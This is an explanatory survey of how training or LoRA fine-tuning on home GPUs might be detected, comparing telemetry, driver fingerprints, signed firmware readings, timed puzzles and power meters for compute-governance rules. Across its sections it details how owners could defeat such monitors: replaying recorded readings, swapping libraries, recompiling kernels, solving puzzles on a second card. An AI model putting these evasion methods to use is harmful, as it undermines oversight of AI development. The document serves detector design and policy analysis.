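# Detecting AI training and fine-tuning on consumer hardware

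## What a detector would have to recognise, and who has proposed one

Detecting AI training on consumer hardware means working out, from measurements of an ordinary home computer, whether its graphics processor (GPU) is training an AI model or doing some other demanding job. The same GPU can also draw the frames of a game, render an animation, simulate airflow over a wing, mine cryptocurrency, or run a chatbot that has already been trained. A detector could sit in the operating system, in the driver (the software the operating system uses to control the GPU), in the chip itself, or in a meter on the power cable. Wherever it sits, it has to determine whether anyone is using the GPU for training. The experiments in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) centre on this question.

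Researchers have mostly studied the detection of AI training in data centres. The policy proposals behind their work concern companies that train very large models on thousands of specialised chips, and the 2026 experiments had the same focus. Rahman and Tajdari included three consumer cards, but only to test whether their classifier would generalise across hardware, and they note that governance proposals generally leave out consumer machines. Anyone designing a detector for homes is therefore relying on evidence gathered for a different purpose.

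### What a graphics processor does

According to NVIDIA's programming guide, GPUs began as fixed-function hardware for real-time 3D graphics. By 2003, programmers could run their own code in some stages of the drawing process. In 2006, NVIDIA introduced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use GPUs for any kind of computation.

GPUs are good at doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Games use this to colour millions of pixels, fluid simulations use it to update millions of grid cells, and neural networks use it to multiply large matrices. A detector cannot identify a single multiplication as part of a game or a model, so any recognisable trace of training would have to come from the sequence of operations and how much memory they occupy.

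### One training step, and what inference leaves out

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training feeds a lot of data through the model and adjusts the numbers in steps. A training run may take thousands or millions of steps.

Each step begins with a forward pass. The GPU takes a batch of examples, pushes them through the model's layers and produces outputs, for instance a guess at the next word of a sentence. The program then scores the guesses with a loss, a number that rises as the guesses get worse. In the backward pass the GPU works back through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. That quantity is the weight's gradient. Last comes the optimizer update, which changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

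new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the person running the training chooses. Then the next batch arrives and the cycle starts again.

Inference, which means running a finished model, uses only forward passes. It has no backward pass or optimizer update, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, and the weights don't change. A chatbot does a forward pass to read the prompt, then more forward passes to write its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

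The two phases missing from inference require much more computation and memory. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so a full training step does roughly three times the arithmetic of inference on the same data. Besides the weights, the machine has to hold a gradient for each weight and the optimizer's running averages, often at higher numerical precision. Thinking Machines, an AI company, estimates in *LoRA Without Regret* that retraining all of a model's weights usually takes about ten times as many chips as running it.

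A detector needs a more precise definition of training than this, because it judges short stretches of measurements. Programs can run several forward and backward passes before each update, which is called gradient accumulation. Gargiulo and Kulp set the length of these cycles so that every five-second training recording contained at least one complete update. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, adopted the same criterion and excluded windows containing only part of a step from the detection rates. The rule is reasonable for an experiment, but a slow home card could easily go longer than five seconds between updates, and the two studies' published detection rates do not cover windows that fall between updates.

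Training computation also does not always change a model. Kimpson classed some recorded runs as training even though they discarded every update they computed and left the model unchanged. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concede in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that their simulated power meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. A detector can measure a pattern of work that usually goes with changing a model, but it cannot determine why someone is changing the model or whether the result is good or dangerous.

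### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Hardly anyone trains a large language model from scratch at home, but people can fine-tune one. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a much smaller set of data, so that it picks up a style or a skill. It uses the same training step, repeated far fewer times. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation used in the original training run (called pre-training). The largest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model.

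Small runs can still have large effects. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheaper still. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. For each weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

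W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant and B and A are two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Only those numbers get updated. The paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021) by Hu and colleagues, reports that on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, it can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the GPU memory needed by a factor of three.

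Thinking Machines found that LoRA generally performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It does worse when the data exceed what the added weights can store, and in some settings when training uses large batches of examples. LoRA also needs only slightly more hardware than running the model. A home computer that can run a model with some memory to spare can therefore probably fine-tune it too, so a detector cannot rely on high memory use to identify training.

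LoRA reduces the arithmetic too. A LoRA run still has to carry the error signal back through the frozen layers, but it can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, which are about half the work of an ordinary backward pass. This brings the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass arithmetic closer to one than to the two that Rahman and Tajdari describe as a physical constraint on anyone hiding training. The update also finishes quickly because it changes few numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp give this as the reason LoRA was the hardest kind of training for them to detect when its operator mixed it with inference. LoRA still counts as training because the added weights change what the model does, and it is probably the main case for a home detector.

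### Compute thresholds

The wish to detect training comes from rules that set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

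The best-known American example was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report to the government on the training of any model that used more than 10^26 operations, the protection of its weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

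*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the main reason for counting operations, even though the concern is what a model can do: a threshold identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance with little effort, though imperfectly. Heim and Koessler add that compute correlates with a model's abilities, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. They want it used only as a first filter, followed by closer tests of the model.

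An A100 running at full theoretical speed would need about 10,000 years to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations. It would reach the biological threshold in around ten years, and ten such chips would reach it in one. No single home machine will ever cross the general threshold, so a rule of that type gives no reason to monitor single home machines. A home detector would need some other justification, such as a rule about fine-tuning for particular purposes or a fear that somebody might pool thousands of machines into one training run.

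The American rule no longer applies, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026, instead relies on a classified benchmarking process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, this process assesses a model's abilities in cyber operations to determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The test examines the finished system, so applying it does not require detecting training on a GPU.

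### From weight snapshots to workload classification

Research on detecting training goes back to March 2023, before either order. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how governments could verify that nobody, including a rival state, was conducting a large training run that broke agreed rules. The proposal is modelled on nuclear inspection. Firmware (the low-level software built into a chip) would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory. It would also record a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that the owner cannot later match with different weights. The owner would keep a transcript of the training, including the data and settings, and an inspector would check that this transcript would have produced the weights in the snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a secret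 stock.

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip, which keeps the scheme affordable for big runs. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the forbidden run and logged at least one snapshot. If inspectors examine s chips, they miss every time with probability (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p they need

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

A smaller run occupies fewer chips, so q falls and s rises. Shavit calculates that, with a world stock of ten million chips, a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month would require some 77,000 inspections a year for a run of about 10^25 FLOP, and about 2.4 million for a run the size of GPT-3's (3 × 10^23 FLOP). A LoRA run on a gaming card is several orders of magnitude smaller still, so random inspection is hopeless and the only way to find the run is to monitor every machine.

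Shavit excluded personal computers from the proposal and called hardware-level enforcement on them "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Later research grew out of a problem Shavit acknowledged with data-centre chips. These chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw "no straightforward way" to determine whether a chip was training a network, and so should be logging snapshots, or was doing an exempt job. Until someone found a reliable method, some chips would have to go unmonitored.

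A year later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, discussed this missing piece under the name "workload classification" and proposed that cloud companies do it. Their scheme first separates AI from graphics and scientific computing, then sorts the AI work by stage, from design through training and fine-tuning to everyday use. Their fairly optimistic view rests on signs of frontier training such as tens of thousands of chips in use together, characteristic traffic between those chips, and little communication with the outside internet. Their simplest method looks only at how much hardware a customer has rented and for how long. A home machine with one graphics card provides almost none of this evidence. Their remark that the card's utilisation should stay fairly constant still applies, but plenty of rendering jobs will show the same pattern.

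Heim and colleagues also noted that earlier classifiers had told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs that the researchers had run themselves. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They were considering a small number of very large customers, and the same error rate could produce far more false reports across many millions of home computers.

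In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) asked, as an open research question, whether anyone can reliably classify computing work as training, inference or unrelated to AI, for example from patterns in how busy the processor is. They said this is difficult because the method must respect customers' privacy and still work when people deliberately add noise or split up their work to evade it. They also warned that hardware monitoring built for the largest developers could become unreasonable surveillance of individuals who use their machines legitimately.

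The first serious attempts at detection under adversarial conditions came in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari classified workloads from the readings that GPUs report about themselves, while Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single data-centre GPU. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a whole data centre, and Kimpson, in a separate study, compared a GPU's current with the work its operator had declared. Comparing current with declared work has no obvious counterpart in a home, where nobody declares what they run. Only Rahman and Tajdari used consumer cards, namely a laptop RTX 4050, a desktop RTX 5080 and an RTX 5090 rented in the cloud. They divided non-AI work into scientific computing, mining, rendering and video processing, and idle machines, with no separate category for games, the main reason most people buy these cards.

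Anyone building or judging a detector for home machines has several questions to answer. Where will it take its measurements, and can the owner tamper with them there? Which patterns distinguish training from a game or a render? Can a classifier learn those patterns on consumer cards, from the card's own readings or an outside meter, and does it still work on a short LoRA run? How many false alarms will innocent owners tolerate, and what should happen to the machine after an alarm? The last question is whether to cover home computers at all, because if the answer is no, the others may not need answering.

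## Choosing where to observe: operating system, driver, chip or power supply

A sensor on the graphics card measures quantities such as power draw. The card's firmware collects the reading, the driver fetches it from the firmware, and a software library passes it to a monitoring program, which stores it or sends it to whoever is checking. Anyone who controls one of these steps can change the reading that later steps receive. Monitoring software is cheap and gives a lot of detail about programs, but the person being observed can alter it. Readings taken by hardware close to the sensor are harder to fake, but most of the hardware a detector would need there does not exist yet.

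Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of people who might hide training. A cloud tenant rents GPU time and controls only their own programs, while the cloud company controls the operating system and hardware. A hardware operator owns the machine and controls all of its software. By that definition, anyone who owns a gaming PC and has its administrator password is a hardware operator.

### The operating system

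An operating system keeps track of which programs are running, which libraries they have loaded and how much of the GPU each one uses. A monitor could read this information with almost no overhead. A program that has loaded PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, and kept the GPU busy for six hours could reasonably be suspected of training a model. But people also use PyTorch to run finished models, so a home image generator working through a long queue would fit the same description.

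The calls a program makes are more informative than its name. *Auto-Instrumentation for GPU Performance using eBPF* (Grcevski, 2025) describes how to capture calls to CUDA with eBPF, a Linux facility for attaching small probes to running software. The probes record memory allocations and launches of kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. They add minimal overhead, and an administrator can switch them on after training has started. Most gaming PCs run Windows, so a detector for them would need a Windows equivalent.

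Software on home machines already sorts GPU work by program. In November 2026, Nvidia's consumer app gained a control that limits how much of the GPU background programs may use, as Judd reports in *Nvidia Adds "GPU App Prioritisation" Feature for Some RTX GPU Owners* (2026). By default, the foreground program gets 80% and everything else shares 20%. The control seems to appear mostly on RTX 50-series cards, and the owner can change the split. A detector could use the same distinction between foreground and background programs, since people usually leave training to run in the background. But video recorders, browsers and AI agents also run there, so background status alone is weak evidence of training.

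The owner can easily defeat all of this by renaming the program, running it in a virtual machine, or starting the computer from a second operating system that has no monitor. A log of running programs is also the most intrusive of the available records, because it covers everything a person does with the computer.

### The driver's view of the work

The driver receives every job that a program sends to the GPU, but as McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues explain in *Penrose* (2025), these jobs arrive as a stream of kernels with no reliable indication of which application they belong to. Their system, which would gather performance statistics for chip designers from users who opt in, recognizes applications by their patterns of kernels. It identifies each kernel by a hash of its binary code, takes a fixed-length run of consecutive kernels, splits the run into overlapping groups of eight, and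 condenses these into a signature of 100 numbers. It compares two signatures by dividing the size of their overlap by the size of their union, and treats them as the same application if the result is above 0.85.

A driver could store fingerprints of common fine-tuning tools and check for matches. Training should stand out reasonably well, since its backward pass needs kernels that inference does not. But if the fingerprints are made from exact binary code, a user can avoid a match by recompiling the kernels with a trivial change, which gives each one a new hash. McDougall and colleagues designed *Penrose* for volunteers, and their security analysis covers servers that snoop on users, not users who lie.

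### The nine standard readings

Instead of the jobs themselves, a monitor can look at their physical effects. NVML, Nvidia's management library, lets ordinary software read a GPU's basic telemetry, meaning the measurements that hardware reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second:

- how busy the GPU is, how busy its memory is, and how much of that memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
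- the clock speeds of the processing cores and of the memory
- the rates at which data leave and enter the card over PCIe, the link to the rest of the computer

Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 supplies these readings without extra configuration, and polling them does not measurably slow the machine. A classifier using only these readings separated training from other work about 98% of the time when nobody was hiding anything. The power readings are also accurate. On an RTX 5080 desktop running ordinary workloads, each extra watt that NVML reported matched about 0.97 extra watts measured by a smart plug at the wall.

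The readings contain no code, weights or training data, so they are far less intrusive than a list of programs. But anyone with a second-by-second log of a gaming PC could still tell when its owner is awake and playing. NVML covers only Nvidia hardware, so a detector meant for all home computers would need equivalents for AMD, Intel and Apple chips, which Rahman and Tajdari did not test.

### Detailed performance counters

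GPUs can also count events inside the chip, such as instructions executed and bytes loaded from memory. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to check the size of a running language model without looking at the model itself. The arithmetic in a matrix multiplication depends on the model's dimensions, so the counts give upper and lower limits on its size. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests claimed sizes 25% below and above the true size, and includes an attack that splits layers into smaller multiplications to make a model look smaller. The experiments ran on an RTX 4090 and an RTX 5080 as well as an H100, so consumer cards can supply the counts. *Wave* does not test for training, but the same counts would probably help detect it.

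Rahman and Tajdari put the slowdown from *Wave* at 1,200 to 5,300%, which means a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. A game running at 60 frames a second would drop to between one and five if it slowed in proportion. They attribute the slowdown to Nsight Compute, the tool *Wave* relies on, which Nvidia made for debugging kernels rather than for continuous monitoring.

Reading the counters less often is much cheaper. McDougall and colleagues measured only an occasional kernel, used only counters that do not require running the kernel again, and reported an average slowdown of 0.045%. If a system samples one kernel in every N, the chance that it catches a particular kernel at least once in u runs is

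1 − (1 − 1/N)^u.

With N = 100 and 1,000 runs, the chance of sampling a given kernel at least once is more than 99.99%. That estimate was meant for runs spread over many users, but training repeats the same kernels at every step, so one machine could build up similar coverage by itself. A short job would leave gaps. In a fine-tuning run of 100 steps, a kernel that appears once per step would have a 37% chance of never being sampled.

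An NVML interface called GPM is a middle option. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) rate it as easy to use, with more and better data than Nvidia's basic command-line tool. Rahman and Tajdari did not use it, but they expect richer counters, such as tensor-core activity, to improve detection.

Chip designers could remove most of the monitoring overhead. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar et al., 2025) proposes a small monitoring unit in each of the GPU's multiprocessors and a validator that compares every kernel's counts with a stored reference. The comparison runs alongside the kernel, so it adds little delay. However, this design requires a new chip and a reference for each legitimate kernel. Preparing those references might be feasible for a data centre with a fixed set of software, but it is harder for home PCs because their owners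 can install new software at any time.

### The owner controls the software that reports

NVML is free and works on cards people already own. The main obstacle on a home machine is that its readings reach the monitor through software that belongs to the person being monitored. That person can record an hour of NVML readings while playing a game, then replace the library with a version that returns the recording during training, so they don't need to make the training itself look like a game. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that anyone with full control of the host computer can also reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Once one skilled person has written a tool to fake the readings, other home users can download it.

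Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and say that their results depend on three guarantees that software alone cannot give:

- **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitor has to take its readings from a place the owner cannot alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware.
- **An authenticated channel.** A key held in hardware has to sign the readings on their way to the verifier, the party doing the checking. Each batch also needs a fresh random number, or the owner could send an old recording with a valid signature.
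- **Secure boot of the monitor.** The machine has to check the monitoring program and its classifier before they run. Otherwise the owner could install a version that labels everything as inference.

These conditions are demanding. If they aren't met, the published detection rates apply only to owners who disguise the workload but don't tamper with the reporting, and forging the report is easier than disguising the workload.

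### Signed readings from firmware and chip

Researchers call functions of this kind hardware-enabled mechanisms, because they build reporting or restrictions into the hardware that does the AI work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could report its own activity. A security module on the chip generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the chip, and the verifier receives the public key before any measurements begin. Meters on the chip then record clock cycles or some other sign of activity, ideally inside a protected area of the processor, and the module signs the result with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that this chip produced the measurements and that nobody changed them afterwards. The signature does not show that the meter measured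 accurately, which is why O'Gara and colleagues list tampering with meters among the likely attacks.

The cheapest place to put such a function is existing firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small control processors on each GPU, some of which have access to everything in it. A firmware update might turn one of them into a monitor. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only code signed by the manufacturer, would stop the owner from replacing that firmware. Rollback protection would stop them from reinstalling an older signed version. Neither protection is perfect. An attacker with physical access to the card can disturb its supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature, and if the chip has no defences against this, the check may wrongly pass.

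Only the manufacturer can sign such an update, so a home detector in firmware needs Nvidia's cooperation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip company might agree because monitoring would help it keep its cheaper products out of the AI training market. Some customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and linked them together for training, which breaches Nvidia's terms of service.

The most secure designs need new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks the chip's work and signs claims about it. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the signing key. This is a reasonable requirement for a data centre, but gamers open their cards to clean them and fit better coolers, so a detector that treated opening a card as an attack would wrongly flag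 many hobbyists.

New hardware would also be slow to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding integrated monitoring to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI. Gaming cards would probably take longer to replace, since owners can keep them as long as they still run their games. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that on-chip metering still needs research and development. Reusing today's performance counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against an adversary because manufacturers designed those counters for debugging.

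### Which guarantees consumer cards offer today

Today's consumer cards do not fully provide any of the three guarantees, and data-centre chips also lack a tamper-resistant read path. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) state in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such read paths, and monitoring firmware that can prove its own integrity, "do not yet exist".

Some data-centre GPUs have part of what an authenticated channel needs. Ansari describes the H100 as having secure boot, keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, and the ability to sign reports about its own state. These are part of a feature called confidential computing, which protects a customer's model and data from the company that hosts them. Nvidia names the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300 as Blackwell products with the feature, all of which are workstation or data-centre products rather than GeForce cards.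 Even on an H100, a signed report that the right firmware has loaded does not provide a signed history of what the chip did afterwards.

Secure boot is the safeguard that home machines come closest to having. Nvidia signs its GPU firmware, and many PCs can check the code that starts the operating system. Neither check covers a monitoring program that runs later under Windows, and an owner can usually turn off the PC's check. A detector could refuse to certify a machine with the check disabled, but someone would then have to decide how to treat people who run Linux or use an older computer.

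A possible remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even an administrator should not be able to change. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether these environments' security assumptions are acceptable for monitoring AI. The assumptions seem less acceptable in a home than in a data centre, because the owner has unlimited, unsupervised physical access to the machine. Monfared and colleagues list several successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions, and note that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its version is meant to resist.

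### A meter outside the computer

A meter on the power cable does not rely on the owner's software. Kimpson and colleagues give this as the main argument for sensors outside the chip, which could also be antennas, microphones or thermal cameras. An inspector can lock such a sensor away in a data centre, but at home the owner also controls the wall socket and can bypass a meter by plugging the computer in somewhere else.

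Power is also an ambiguous signal, because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format and the data. Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on A100 GPUs that, in the worst case, a power trace alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared format. However, they were estimating how much computation took place, and it may be easier to recognise training by its repeating power pattern.

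### Timed puzzles for an untrusted machine

Monfared and colleagues concentrate on the case where the verifier can trust neither the computer nor the GPU, which is also the closest to a home PC. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took, ignoring what the machine reports about itself. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer comes late. The paper also describes settings with a protected area on the host, with Nvidia's confidential computing, or with a secure host and an untrusted GPU.

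They built four kinds of puzzle:

- **Hashing.** The GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target. It can only keep guessing, so if each guess succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p guesses on average. The hash function also uses a lot of memory, which makes it awkward to hand the work to another kind of chip.
- **Sequential delay.** The GPU squares a very large number over and over, keeping the remainder after division each time. Every step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot shorten the chain. This puzzle occupies the GPU's general-purpose cores.
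- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which occupies its tensor cores, the units built for the arithmetic that dominates AI. The verifier confirms the answer with a quick randomised check and doesn't have to repeat the multiplication.
- **Memory residency.** The GPU has to keep a large block of random data in its own memory. At unpredictable moments, the verifier sends a fresh number and asks for a hash that depends on both. If the owner has moved the block into the computer's main memory to make room, the data must come back over PCIe. The extra delay is roughly S/B, where S is the amount of data that has to cross and B is the speed of the link.

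For the hashing, delay and multiplication puzzles, the verifier averages the response time over many rounds. The machine passes if this average is at most 1/λ seconds, where λ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second.

The hashing and delay puzzles ran on a T4, an older data-centre card, and the multiplication and memory puzzles ran on an H100. On the T4, hashing slowed a little when the card was also running TinyLlama, a language model that used about 2 GB of memory, and slowed more with a 9 GB model. On the H100, larger models also delayed the multiplication puzzle more. The memory test gave the clearest result. With a 60 GB block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in main memory than when it was on the GPU, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. Running a model with 72 billion weights pushed part of the block off the card, which caused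 a detectable delay.

In ten-minute tests, the hashing, delay and multiplication puzzles used noticeable extra power, and the hashing and delay puzzles visibly slowed the language model running beside them. The memory test hardly affected power or speed, because the verifier issued its challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes, but it permanently occupies most of the card's memory, which a gamer would notice at once. Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds or measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss real use.

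Even with good thresholds, a late answer would mostly show that the GPU was busy. The competing jobs in these experiments were language models running inference, not training, and any program that uses the same part of the chip can cause the same delay. Comparing puzzles narrows down the cause a little, since a slow multiplication puzzle points to heavy use of the tensor cores, but chatbots and games that sharpen their images with AI use those too. A LoRA run on a small model could also fit in the memory left over beside the random block and pass the residency test.

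An owner with two identical cards could also train on one and solve puzzles on the other. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, but it identifies the GPU model and not the individual card, so it could not tell the two cards apart. They accept this limitation. Their method would suit an agreement that requires particular chips to stay idle, because any late response would then be suspicious. Home users have not agreed to keep their GPUs idle, and a late response probably means they are playing a game.

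For a home detector built now, NVML is the sensible starting point. It costs almost nothing, reveals relatively little about the owner and already works on Nvidia's consumer cards. But it is reliable only if the owner doesn't tamper with the reporting software. Detecting training by owners who do tamper would require hardware that no company currently sells to gamers.

| Observation point | What it can show | Cost | How a home owner could falsify it | Available on consumer cards? |
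|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Programs, libraries, each program's share of the GPU | Very low, but intrusive | Rename programs, use a virtual machine or start another system | Yes |
| Driver's stream of kernels | Sequence of GPU jobs, matches with known training tools | Probably low | Recompile the kernels or modify the driver | Possible, but untested for catching training |
| NVML readings | Activity, memory, power, temperature, clocks, PCIe traffic | No measurable slowdown at one reading a second | Replace the library or replay old readings | Yes, on Nvidia cards since 2016 |
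| Detailed counters | Instructions and memory traffic for each kernel | 13 to 54 times the running time with *Wave*, far less with sparse sampling | Reset, forge or suppress the counters | Yes, on the RTX 4090 and 5080 |
| Signed readings from firmware or chip | Potentially any of the chip's own measurements | Manufacturer's help and probably years of development | Attack the chip physically | No |
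| Timed puzzles | Whether the GPU or its memory is occupied | Extra power and slower work, or most of the card's memory | Solve the puzzles on a second identical card | Not tested |
| Outside power meter | The machine's total power draw over time | Extra equipment in each home | Bypass the meter or shape the power draw | Yes, with separate equipment |

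## How training differs from gaming, rendering, science and running a model

A monitor that polls NVML once a second gets nine columns of numbers, and its designer has to decide which patterns in them indicate training. The candidates are heavy use of the tensor cores, a cycle that repeats with every training step, the way memory fills up, traffic between cards, and the number formats in use. Each rules out only some of the other jobs a home computer does.

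### Matrix multiplication on tensor cores

A game does most of its drawing on the GPU's general-purpose cores, while neural networks rely on the tensor cores to multiply matrices. A GPU whose tensor cores stay busy for hours is therefore probably running AI of some kind.

Some research computing centres already sort their GPUs this way. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a dashboard that uses fixed thresholds to put each GPU into one of twelve categories. The dashboard shows "tensor-heavy compute" when the tensor cores are active at least 50% of the time and the GPU's multiprocessors at least 60%. The documentation explains this category as "DL training or large-scale inference at peak tensor throughput" (DL is deep learning). This is good enough for an administrator looking for idle hardware, but a training detector has to separate training from inference.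 These thresholds can't do that because both workloads multiply the same matrices.

Matrix multiplication doesn't prove that a job is AI, either. The 25 non-AI workloads that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded include 16-bit and 8-bit matrix multiplications, convolutions and softmax, each run alone in a loop. Neural networks commonly use all of these operations, so a detector that treated any one of them as proof of AI would have mislabeled some of these workloads as AI.

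The backward pass looks more promising, since only training has one. Take a single layer with inputs X, weights W and outputs Y = WX. If W has n rows and n columns and the batch contains b tokens, the forward pass takes about 2n²b operations. The backward pass starts from G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, and needs two products of the same size:

gradient for the weights = GXᵀ

gradient for the layer below = WᵀG

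Those two products are why the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari are right that no disguise can remove this extra work, but it only helps a detector if somebody declares how much data the machine processed, and home users don't. Without that figure, total arithmetic can't distinguish training on a million tokens from running a model on three million, because both take about the same amount.

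### Games now run neural networks too

Tensor-core activity used to distinguish AI from games fairly well, but it has become less reliable since 2018, when Nvidia released DLSS, a set of AI techniques for games. With DLSS, the GPU draws a smaller image or fewer frames, and a neural network fills in the rest. According to Nvidia, the DLSS 4.5 techniques together can generate 23 of every 24 pixels. The upscaling model in that version uses five times more compute, and Nvidia lists it as available in over 400 games.

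DLSS 5, released on 3 September 2026 with the basketball game *NBA 2K27*, moves games further in this direction. NVIDIA's *DLSS 5* describes it as a one-step diffusion model. Diffusion models, which many AI image generators use, normally refine a picture over many passes, but this one makes a single pass on every frame. It takes the frame the game has drawn, along with motion data, and repaints the lighting and materials. It runs on the player's own RTX 50-series card, at resolutions up to 4K.

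Tom's Hardware's *We explored early DLSS 5 performance with community mods* reports that DLSS 5 takes 8 milliseconds per 4K frame, a figure from Nvidia's technical paper that the site's own tests matched. A game running at 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame, so the network would take nearly half of that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia doubles DLSS 5 performance, reduces 4K VRAM usage by 20%* reports that in October Nvidia cut the model to about 118 million parameters and made it twice as fast. At that speed, the network would take about a quarter of the frame time. The Kempner dashboard labels a GPU "tensor compute" once its tensor cores are active 15% of the time and its multiprocessors 40%. A game with DLSS 5 might well meet both thresholds, but confirming this would take a measurement, because the tensor cores don't work in every cycle while the network runs.

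An exemption list of DLSS 5 games wouldn't solve the problem. TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?* describes modders adding the model to many games without official support, even though it still slows games down a lot. NVIDIA's *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026) announces more official releases.

Nvidia trained DLSS 5's model beforehand, so the player's card runs only forward passes during play. The network runs once per frame, dozens or hundreds of times a second, and the rest of the game's load changes as the player moves around. The operating system can also detect that the program is sending frames to the display, which a training program has no reason to do. These differences should be enough to tell such a game from training, but Rahman and Tajdari published their classifier in June 2026, before DLSS 5 came out, and it has no category for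 games. Its false-positive rate on games that use DLSS 5 is unknown.

### Why a fixed rule on arithmetic intensity fails

Another candidate is the balance between calculating and fetching data. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from the GPU's memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes moved

It determines what limits the program's speed. In the roofline model, a standard way of analysing performance, the highest speed a program can reach is the smaller of two numbers:

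the chip's peak arithmetic speed, or memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

A program with low intensity is memory-bound: its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. One with high intensity is compute-bound.

A chatbot writing an answer for one person has low intensity. For each new token, it multiplies every n-by-n weight matrix by a single column of numbers. That takes 2n² operations, and the GPU reads n² weights of two bytes each, so it does about one operation per byte. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) gives the same explanation for why memory bandwidth limits text generation. Training handles thousands of tokens at once and uses each weight many times after reading it. Gargiulo and Kulp used batches of eight examples with 512 tokens each in most of their training recordings. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a batch of that size requires roughly 1,400 operations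 per byte in the forward pass.

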